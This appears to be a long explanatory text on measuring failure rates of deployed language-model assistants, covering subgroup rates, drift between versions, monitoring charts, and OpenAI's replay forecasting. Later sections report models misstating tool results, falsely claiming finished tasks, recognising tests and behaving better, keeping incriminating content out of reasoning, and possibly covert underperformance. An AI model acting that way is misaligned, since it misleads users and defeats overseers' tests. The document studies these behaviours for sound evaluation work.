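The first test of this method used points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The classifier's error rate averaged 0.30% across the cells. Weighting each cell by how often its inputs occur in use raised the average to 0.49%, because inputs were most common near the border between the two labels, where the classifier made most of its mistakes.

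The upper confidence bound was also 0.49% after rounding, but the classifier's error rate on an ordinary test set was 1.8%. If the test set represented the same profile, the two figures should have estimated the same quantity. The method may explain part of the gap. When a cell contains no labelled data, Dong and colleagues take the classifier's majority prediction as the correct label. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the method records no failures there.

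Photographs have too many possible cells to check them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into a short list of numbers, estimate frequencies from the compressed versions and test a random sample of cells. They applied this method to handwritten digits, small photographs, a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises objects such as pipes, and a real wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs.

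In each case, Dong and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images slightly altered to fool the classifier. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate for the digits, the photographs and the underwater vehicle. For the wheeled robot, it reduced a standard accuracy score from 0.98 to about 0.81, which a test of robustness alone would not have shown. They concluded that a loss this large can make a classifier less reliable overall.

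The method assumes that the data represent real use, but developers often collect equal numbers of each kind of image. It also assumes that inputs are spread evenly within a cell, whereas real pictures vary less regularly, for example with the lighting. For photographs, the confidence bound does not account for errors in the estimated frequencies or in the robustness of each cell. The method would be even harder to apply to text, because deleting "not" changes very little of a message but can reverse a customer's request.

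### Failure rates for groups of users

Even a correct average failure rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of users. Suppose 5% of the phone company's conversations are in Spanish and the rest are in English.

| Language | Share of use | Failure rate | Failures in two million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 0.2% | 3,800 |
| Spanish | 5% | 6.0% | 6,000 |
| All | 100% | 0.49% | 9,800 |

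The assistant's overall failure rate meets a limit of 0.5%, but it fails Spanish speakers 30 times as often as English speakers. If failures are independent, a customer who has ten conversations in Spanish has a 46% chance of at least one failure, compared with 2% in English.

The right profile depends on the claim. The operator needs the average failure rate to predict how many complaints its staff will handle, but it should base a promise to a Spanish-speaking customer on the Spanish rate. Zhao argues that companies should always assess reliability for specified users. Users may also differ in what they need from an answer, and graders may not resemble users. A reviewer with weak Spanish could approve a misleading explanation because it looks fluent.

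Finer profiles require more test conversations. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that one group's failure rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 conversations without a failure, so 50 groups need 30,000. If a group accounts for one conversation in 1,000, a random sample would need about 600,000 conversations to include 600 from that group, unless the company deliberately looks for them. Testing more groups also makes it more likely that some will pass by chance. If all 50 had failure rates of exactly 0.5%, we would expect two or three to pass. Raising the confidence level for each group to 99.9% prevents most of these errors, but requires about 1,400 failure-free conversations per group, or 70,000 in total.

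The number of classes grows quickly when a company combines several characteristics. Twenty subjects, ten languages, five types of account and four age bands make 4,000 classes, so a sample of 10,000 conversations averages 2.5 per class. Estimating each class separately then gives very cautious results. Under Haensel and colleagues' formula, 10,000 clean tests in a single class give an estimated pfd of about one in 10,000, but the same tests spread evenly over 100 classes give about one in 100. Sharing results between groups, as HIP-LLM does between subdomains, makes the estimates less cautious, but it also moves an unusual group's estimate towards the average, which could hide the problem the company is looking for.

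Another objection is privacy, because the company has to ask customers for their age or disability, or guess it, to calculate failure rates by group. If a class contains only two or three customers, the reviewers who read their billing conversations may also be able to identify them. Zhao accepts that privacy limits and small groups will sometimes leave the data compatible with several different failure rates. He suggests that the company then give a cautious bound or state that the evidence does not support the claim. Splitting by language is easier to defend than splitting by age or disability, because reviewers can see the language in the conversation and the company doesn't need to collect more data.

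## Changes in the system and its use over time

A sample that matches last month's conversations can still give the phone company a poor estimate of next year's failure rate. The calculations so far assume that conversations fail independently and with the same probability. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, describe this assumption as "a frozen system in an unchanging environment", but few language-model services go a year without changes.

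### Three kinds of change

The system changes when its owner alters the model's weights, its standing instructions (the system prompt), its tools, the documents it searches, or the software and hardware that run it. Its use changes when different people use it or the same people ask different things. The grading changes when the company rewrites the criterion or replaces the grader. Zhao argues for distinguishing these three kinds of change because each can invalidate a different part of a claim.

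Suppose 90% of the assistant's conversations are about ordinary bills, and it fails in 0.1% of them. The other 10% are about charges abroad, and it fails in 4% of those.

| What changes | Share of charges abroad | Their failure rate | Failures the grader catches | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 4% | all | 0.49% |
| System: an update handles foreign charges worse | 10% | 8% | all | 0.89% |
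| Use: the holiday season begins | 20% | 4% | all | 0.88% |
| Grading: a new grader is too lenient | 10% | 4% | half | 0.25% |
| System and use: the worse update arrives as the holidays end | 5% | 8% | all | 0.50% |
| System and grading: the worse update arrives with the lenient grader | 10% | 8% | half | 0.45% |

When the worse update arrives as the holidays end, the measured rate barely changes, even though customers with foreign charges now experience twice as many failures. If the update instead arrives at the same time as the lenient grader, the company reports a slight improvement even though the true rate has risen to 0.89%.

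The company can check separately whether the system, the grading or the mix of conversations has changed. It can test for a change in the system by running the old test questions through the new version and keeping the old grader. It can test for a change in grading by giving the new grader a set of old transcripts, and it can use the logs to see whether the mix of conversations has changed.

### Failures that rose while the model stayed the same

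In April 2024, users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 models had got worse since launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software, so he could not see where drift could happen.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. From 5 August, one bug sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers.

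The other two bugs affected how the servers chose each token. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other, in a compiler, sometimes excluded the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 hid the compiler bug until engineers deleted the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

The 16% is the share of requests exposed to the routing bug, and many of those may still have received good answers. Anthropic gave no failure rate. If the bug spoiled one in 100 of the answers to misrouted requests, it would have added 0.8 failures per 10,000 requests at first and 16 per 10,000 in the worst hour. Exposure also varied by platform. The routing bug never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service, and it affected less than 0.0004% on Google's.

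Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the routing bug from 5 August to 4 September. The company's evaluations missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations that would run continuously on the live service. Some engineers thought this was the wrong lesson. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time.

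A similar episode followed in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, to shorten waiting times. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had taken earlier steps. The fix came on 10 April.
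- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. It removed the instruction four days later.

Customers who reached the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected. One Claude Code user, a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD, called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks" (Fortune, 2026). Yet the bug in clearing old reasoning had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, and an unrelated change had suppressed it in most of the sessions where engineers might have noticed it. The instruction about short answers had also passed several weeks of testing. Engineers saw a drop only when they ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% decline.

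Both accounts come from the company, and neither gives the number of answers that failed. They are good evidence that failures can rise without any change to the weights, but weak evidence of how large the rise was. A phone company that rents its model from a supplier would have more difficulty than Anthropic did, because it may not learn that the supplier has changed something.

### Carrying evidence over to a new version

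After an update, the company could treat the assistant as untested and start counting again. IEC 61508 is about this strict, since it accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*. They say this is arguably too severe, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability and the old record is still relevant, though less so.

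The opposite policy is to give the new version full credit for the old one's record. Between the two, an assessor can state a confidence, c, that the new version is no worse than the old. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out the least favourable conclusion from that belief. If the old version's pfd is known to be p, the new version's expected pfd is at most

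c × p + (1 − c) × 1

This is conservative Bayesian inference again, with all the doubt placed on a version that fails every time.

Suppose the old assistant has handled enough conversations for the company to know that its pfd is one in 100,000, which means 20 failures in a year of two million conversations. The company is 99% confident that the new version is no worse. In the worst case, the remaining 1% doubt raises the expected number of failures next year to 20,020, about 1,000 times as many.

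As before, a short test with no failures recovers most of the loss. The method of Littlewood and colleagues gives the following worst cases for this example.

| Clean conversations with the new version | Expected failures next year, 1% doubt | Expected failures next year, 10% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,020 | 200,018 |
| 100 | 94 | 802 |
| 1,000 | 27 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 21 | 28 |

Without the old record, the company would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure to support an upper bound of one in 100,000 on the failure rate. The test must still match real use. A thousand test conversations typed without a pause would not have revealed the Claude Code bug that began after a session had been idle for an hour.

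The expected number can't fall below 20, the old version's figure, however long the test. Using the assessor's whole range of beliefs about the old version as the prior for the new one could give a lower number, but Littlewood and colleagues show that this can be too optimistic, even if the new version is certain to be at least as good. Suppose the assessor thinks the old version has a 90% chance of a pfd of one in 100,000 and a 10% chance of failing half the time. If the assessor uses these beliefs for the new version, 100 conversations without a failure almost rule out the bad possibility. But the update may have improved a bad version only enough that it fails once in 100 conversations on average. It would then have a 37% chance of passing the same test, and the expected pfd after the test would be about 40 times higher than the assessor thinks.

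Beyond some point, a longer failure-free record for the old version can increase the testing that the new version needs. Salako and colleagues consider a driverless car that moves from one city to another, where the second city represents the new version. As the car accumulates miles without a death in the first city, the mileage needed in the second falls at first, but beyond roughly 500 million miles in their examples it rises again, without limit. An extremely long clean record suggests that the car is extremely safe in the first city, so the claim that it is no worse in the second becomes very demanding. The assessor's doubt is then concentrated on the possibility that the car is extremely safe in the first city but dangerous in the second. An assessor who can rule out that combination on other grounds should reflect that in the prior.

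All of this depends on a realistic value for the doubt. Salako and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar changes have made similar systems worse. If two of the phone company's last 40 updates raised the failure rate, a doubt of 5% is a reasonable start, provided the company would have noticed any others that did.

### Rescaling a bound when the pattern of use changes

When the use changes and the program does not, engineers can sometimes adjust an old bound instead of discarding it. Bishop, in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, does this for conventional programs. He starts with a single fault that causes a failure with probability λ on each test. The chance that it stays hidden for T tests and causes a failure on the next is λ(1 − λ)^T, which is always less than 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. If testers repair each fault when it first shows itself,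 a program that began with N faults therefore has a failure probability of at most

N/(eT)

With 12 faults and 10,000 tests, the bound is 4.4 failures in 10,000.

Bishop rescales the bound by counting how often each stretch of code runs in the test and in real use. He divides the second count by the first and averages the ratios, giving longer stretches more weight. For example, suppose a program has a ten-line opening that always runs, followed by one of two ten-line branches. Testing used the first branch 99% of the time, but real use splits evenly. The ratios are 1 for the opening, 0.505 for the first branch and 50 for the second. Their average is 17.2, so the bound is multiplied by about 17. If testing had split evenly between the branches, the average would be 1 for any later pattern of use.

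The guarantee based on classes of demand, which Bishop and Povyakalo later developed into a confidence bound, would use the largest ratio, 50. Bishop can use the average ratio because he assumes that a fault is equally likely in every line of code. He also assumes that each fault sits in one stretch of code and causes failures in proportion to how often that code runs.

He tried the method on a program that calculates a reactor's power and decides whether to shut it down. Testing with mostly mid-range readings and then operating with mostly extreme ones gave a scale factor of 346, which would raise the bound from 4.4 in 10,000 to 15%. The opposite switch gave a factor of 6. For the changes of use he plotted, the failure rates he calculated from the program's 12 known faults stayed below the rescaled bounds.

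A language model has no comparable list of lines to count, so the phone company has to reweight by class of conversation. Bishop's method could still apply to the ordinary code around the model, such as the program that looks up a customer's account.

### Noticing that a claim has expired

Zhao recommends setting a validity period, listing the changes that trigger an earlier reassessment, and monitoring lightly between full tests to catch unannounced changes. For this monitoring, the company grades a random sample of live conversations every day and watches for a rise in failures.

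Testing each week's sample separately at the 5% level would give a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Quality engineers instead use control charts that allow for repeated looks. One type, the cumulative sum chart, adds up the evidence from day to day. Suppose the claimed rate is one failure in 10,000 conversations and the company wants to know if it doubles. The company keeps a score that starts at zero, adds 1 point for each failure, and subtracts 1.44 points for every 10,000 conversations graded. It subtracts 1.44 because the old rate and the doubled rate explain the count equally well at 1.44 failures per 10,000. The score never goes below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 5. The chart is in effect a sequential test that starts again whenever the evidence favours the old rate.

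If failures are independent and the rate has not changed, this chart gives a false alarm about once in 1.16 million graded conversations. If the rate doubles, the chart sounds the alarm after 71,000 graded conversations on average. A company that grades 1,000 conversations a day would therefore have a false alarm about every three years and would notice a doubling after 71 days on average. By then the assistant would have held about 390,000 conversations and failed in about 78 of them instead of 39. Grading all 5,500 daily conversations would cut the delay to 13 days, but there would be a false alarm about every seven months.

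The same chart detects large changes much sooner. At 1,000 conversations a day, it would raise an alarm in about a week if the rate rose tenfold. In the routing bug illustration, where the wrong server spoiled one answer in 100, the early phase would have slightly less than doubled a failure rate of one in 10,000, so the chart would probably have missed it during the 24 days before the load-balancing change. If misrouting had stayed at the worst hour's 16%, the chart would have raised an alarm in about four days.

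These delays assume that people check every flag the automatic grader raises. The company should also run some old conversations with known verdicts through the grader each week, so that it does not mistake a change in the grading for a change in the assistant. Complaints are useful too, and Anthropic relied on them in both episodes, but they come only from people who choose to complain. In March 2026, Anthropic at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

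### Users who respond to the system

The mix of conversations also depends on how well the assistant works. Suppose an update halves the failure rate in both classes of the earlier example, to 0.05% for ordinary bills and 2% for charges abroad. Customers who used to phone about foreign charges notice the improvement and start asking the assistant, so conversations about these charges rise from 10% to 25% of the total. The overall failure rate then rises from 0.49% to 0.54%, even though the rate in each class has fallen.

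Conversely, an assistant's failure rate can fall even if the assistant has not improved. If customers learn that it gets foreign charges wrong and ask about them less, so that these questions drop to 4% of the total, the failure rate falls to 0.26%. Customers with those questions now phone the company or give up. A long record without failures may therefore be partly due to customers avoiding questions the assistant gets wrong, and an announcement that the new version understands foreign charges would bring those questions back. The evidence carried over from the old version then needs one allowance for the new version and another for its new use. If the company has a 5% doubt about each, the combined doubt could be as high as 10%.

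To separate the two effects, the company can report a second failure rate calculated with the old mix, much as a price index uses a fixed basket of goods. For the improved assistant this rate is 0.25%, half the original. It would not reflect a shift within a class, such as customers trusting the assistant with more complicated foreign bills than before, so the company also needs new test conversations from after the release.

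How quickly users adapt is hard to predict. When Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, it added notices and a selector to let users restore the higher level, but most users kept the lower setting.

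## Replaying real conversations to predict failure rates before release

Monitoring detects a worse version of an assistant only after customers have started using it. To estimate the failure rate before release, a company can replay old conversations, replacing the old version's reply with one from the new version. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI and compared their forecasts for ChatGPT with the rates they measured after release.

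### How the method works

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, and call this a prefix.
2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment built to resemble the live service.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
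4. The researchers add what the audit finds and freeze the grading instructions. The share of replies that the grader flags for each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader judges live conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

This method counts each reply, rather than each conversation, as one demand. If every conversation has five replies and the model fails in 10 of every 100,000 replies, between 10 and 50 of every 100,000 conversations contain a failure, depending on how much the failures cluster in the same conversations. The replay stops before the user can react to the new reply. In early experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

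Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models that OpenAI released between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The grader, also a GPT-5 model, looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve content that OpenAI does not allow, and most of the other nine involve misleading the user, for example by inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Not all of the failures are accidental, since some consist of complying with a harmful request, but the sample includes such requests as often as users made them.

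The data come only from people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. The data exclude temporary chats, OpenAI employees, the business product ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attached files, the coding tool Codex and everything sent through OpenAI's programming interface. A phone company would normally use a model through that interface, so it could not assume that these rates apply to its assistant.

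### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues made 60 forecasts, one for each kind of misbehaviour in each of the three later models. The correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, such as predicting 15 or 6.7 failures when the true figure is 10.

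The high correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the observed rates correlate at about 0.88 with the forecasts and at about 0.87 with the old rates for GPT-5.2, so assuming that nothing would change would have worked almost as well.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
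|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, the largest error for GPT-5.4. Replay predicted that the rate would fall, but it tripled. Replay did correctly predict that misstatements about tools would triple.

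Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that replay would forecast better than last period's rates before looking at the results. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of failures. Replay scored better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but slightly worse on average, and the test did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). The most common failures influence this average most. Replay's error on invented facts cancelled out its success with misstatements about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

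Replay had a smaller error than last period's rate in 8 of the 11 cases where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less. Williams and colleagues argue that large changes matter most for a release decision. But nobody knows in advance which rates will change, and a baseline that predicts no change is bound to do badly on cases selected because they changed.

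They also compared replay with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covers 27 cases, made up of nine kinds of forbidden content across three releases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties, because no model produced any extremist content on them. Without those three cases, replay was right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, replay was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

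This supports the earlier argument that inputs chosen to cause failures predict failure rates in use poorly, but 13 cases are too few to say how much better replay is. Replay also predicted rates more accurately for six of the nine kinds of forbidden content in GPT-5.4 (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

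The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It replaced them on 20 April, after the release, once it had improved the replay environment. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until 21 April, so the team still made the final forecasts without knowing the outcome.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users send different messages to the new model or because the replay environment differs from the live service. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own live conversations. Let F be the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, R the rate from replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations, and A the actual rate in use. Then

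F/A = (F/R) × (R/A)

F/R measures the effect of the changed conversations, because the model and the environment are the same in both replays. R/A measures the effect of the environment, because the model and the mix of conversations are the same. The two errors can cancel out, so a forecast can be right by luck, for example if the old conversations double the estimate and the environment halves it.

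For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The estimate for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, and the changed conversations can explain a factor of no more than 2.5, so the environment must have reduced the estimate at least eightfold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service, a problem they have since corrected.

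This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a test environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the estimate of 2.5 comes from replays in the same faulty environment. If that environment suppresses a behaviour, comparing two sets of conversations inside it may not show how much changing the conversations matters.

Removing personal details can also make replayed conversations less realistic. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report published with the model, warns that this step may cause responses to be wrongly flagged as containing invented facts, possibly more often for one model than for another.

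OpenAI has had difficulty repeating the fifth step. It reports in the GPT-5.6 system card that it had changed the replay software too much to check its GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. Replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave a median environment error of 1.5. To limit the effect of such errors, OpenAI compared replays of GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, so that any bias common to both would cancel out. It found no calculator hacking in the GPT-5.6 replay, but this is reassuring only if the new software no longer suppresses that behavior.

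### Changes during a single deployment

Failure rates also changed while each model was in service. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, but the largest changes overall were between models. Some of the variation during a model's time in service came from OpenAI adjusting its system prompts and other settings, so it does not reflect changes in users alone.

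Williams and colleagues sampled prefixes from long periods to cover seasonal differences, but concluded that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts. Their check of GPT-5.4 covered only the second and third weeks after release, so it does not show how long a forecast stays accurate.

### Finding new kinds of failure

The audit in the third step looks for failures that nobody has thought to count. Williams and colleagues report that it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which the behaviour first appeared. They ran this test afterwards, on a fairly common behaviour they already knew about, so the result is limited evidence that the audit would find other failures.

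An audit of GPT-5.4's live conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. To estimate how common an undetected kind could be, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would detect any kind that occurred at least ten times in the sample of 700,000 conversations. They also assumed that there were at most ten new kinds, and divided a 5% error allowance among them, giving 0.5% each. A behaviour expected to occur 20 times has about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times, so the upper limit on each kind's rate is 20 in 700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000. The statistics are sound, but the conclusion fails if the audit misses a behaviour that occurs ten times or more.

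### Simulating tools for coding agents

Replay is harder for an agent that edits files and sends network requests. The original files and services may have changed since the conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to imitate the agent's tools. They tested this approach on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees.

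The imitation was much more realistic when the second model had extra information: the original session, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Williams and colleagues showed another model pairs of session endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. This judging model chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with it. If it could not tell them apart, it would choose the simulated ending about 50% of the time.

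That does not prove that the simulation is accurate, because this judge may have missed differences that would affect an agent's behaviour. In OpenAI's later tests, GPT-5.6 was the judge and chose the simulated ending only about 42% of the time. Better evidence comes from real use. OpenAI's replays predicted that GPT-5.6 would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring inside the company then showed an increase of similar size, though OpenAI did not publish the figures.

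### Systems that recognise a test

Replay can also reduce the risk that a model recognises a test and behaves differently. If it does, even a test with the right mix of questions does not represent real use. Let r be the share of tests that a model recognises, q₁ its failure rate when it recognises a test and q₂ its failure rate in real use. If it treats the tests it does not recognise like real use, then

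measured rate = r × q₁ + (1 − r) × q₂

Suppose a model fails in 100 of every 100,000 real conversations, never fails when it recognises a test, and recognises 99% of tests. The measured rate is 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times too low. A longer test would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. Reweighting would not correct it either, because it assumes the model treats each kind of input the same way in the test as in use.

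OpenAI reports in a research post that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some behavioural tests. To see whether replay avoids this problem, Williams and colleagues compared real conversations, replayed ones and conventional tests, all with GPT-5.2.

| Sign that the model might recognise a test | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
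| The model's written reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model's written reasoning discusses how others oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The first row shows what the model can detect when asked, and the other two show what it wrote without being asked. Replay is close to real use on all three measures. It may even arouse slightly less suspicion than real use. A comment on the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this could be because fewer tools fail in replay, since unexpected tool errors can make a model suspect a test.

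The advantage was smaller with a newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Astra also had fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 (34 compared with 73). This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance if flags are independent, but Astra may have behaved better partly because it suspected a test more often.

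OpenAI checked this by leaving out tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Test awareness that appears in the written reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but awareness that the model doesn't write down still could. The same system card says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Transformer, a news site, quotes OpenAI admitting that it would probably not notice if the model covertly underperformed in tests.

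### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers cannot repeat the ChatGPT study because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

Replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations predicted failure rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, versus 50% by guessing. They are useful for rough comparisons but too inaccurate to show that a model meets a strict limit.

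*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks than for the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, so the dataset includes little of the work that agents now do.

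Outsiders also cannot see the full written reasoning of OpenAI's models, which graders use to judge whether a false statement was deliberate. In the main study, the average error for misleading behaviour was a factor of 2.5 when the grader could see the reasoning and 3.1 when it could not, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found a similar increase overall, from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

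OpenAI also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also appeared in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, the two rankings were almost the same. However, OpenAI had no private data from the other companies, so it could not check whether either ranking matches failure rates in real use.

### Failures too rare to replay

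Like other tests on ordinary inputs, replay can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing it. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling for such rare failures, but it cannot reveal failures that depend on abilities the old model lacked. If the phone company lets its assistant cancel contracts for the first time, replaying last year's billing conversations may never create a situation where the assistant could cancel the wrong one.

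## Failures linked across queries

The rule of three counts every conversation as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose one customer of the phone company has an unusual discount and appears in ten test conversations. The assistant will probably misread the discount in all ten or in none, so after the first conversation, the other nine add little information.

### How failures become linked

Zhao lists several things that requests can share, including a user, an incident, a version of a retrieved document, a cache of answers and a route through the servers. Earlier replies also affect later ones in the same conversation. These links can distort the estimated failure rate, the uncertainty around it, or the number of failures on the worst day.

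| Link | Estimated rate | Uncertainty | Worst day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns in one conversation | Wrong if testers start each turn afresh | Too small if testers count turns | Little change, since one customer suffers |
| Queries from one user | Wrong if heavy users are over-represented | Too small if testers count queries | Little change |
| A shared document or cache | Depends on which version the test happened to use | Far too small | Much worse, since everyone who asks about the subject gets the same error |
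| One faulty update | Unaffected by the fault if the test came first | Depends on the number of updates, not queries | Worst of all, since the fault can reach every user |
| Agents that copy each other | Wrong if testers run each agent alone | Too small if testers count agents | Much worse, since a whole team can fail |

The estimated failure rate is wrong when the test leaves out a link between failures that exists in real use. For example, an assistant that misunderstands a bill in its first reply may repeat the mistake in the next four, but a tester who asks each question in a new session will not see the mistake carry over. Links do not bias the average by themselves, because expected failures add up whether or not they occur together.

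### Effective sample size

Suppose a test contains n replies, with m replies to each user. Score a reply 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, so that each score has variance v = p(1 − p), where p is the failure probability. Let ρ be the correlation between any two replies to the same user, and suppose that different users are independent. The variance of one user's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

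m × v + m(m − 1) × ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

There are n/m users. Adding up their variances and dividing by n² gives the variance of the measured failure rate:

v × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / n

With independent replies, the variance would be v divided by the number of replies. The effective sample size is the number of independent replies that would give the same variance:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

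Suppose 200 users each receive ten replies, and failures in replies to the same user have a correlation of 0.2. When failures are rare, this means that if one reply to a user fails, any other reply to that user has roughly a 20% chance of failing. The divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 2,000 replies count as about 714 independent ones. If none of the 2,000 fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 0.42%, compared with 0.15% if all the replies were independent.

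This bound is approximate because the formula matches the variance of the measured rate, whereas the rule of three depends on the chance of seeing no failures. Two patterns of failure with the same correlation can differ in that chance. Suppose one user in 60 gets failures in a fifth of the assistant's replies, and all other users get none. The assistant's failure rate is 0.33%, and it has a 5% chance of passing the test, so the correct bound for this pattern is 0.33%. When failures are rare and every user has the same number of replies, any error in the formula's bound makes it too high, provided that ρ is right.

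A test with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, so the company has to take a value from earlier tests. If it has no such value, it can set ρ to 1, which amounts to counting users instead of replies. The bound is then 3/200, or 1.5%.

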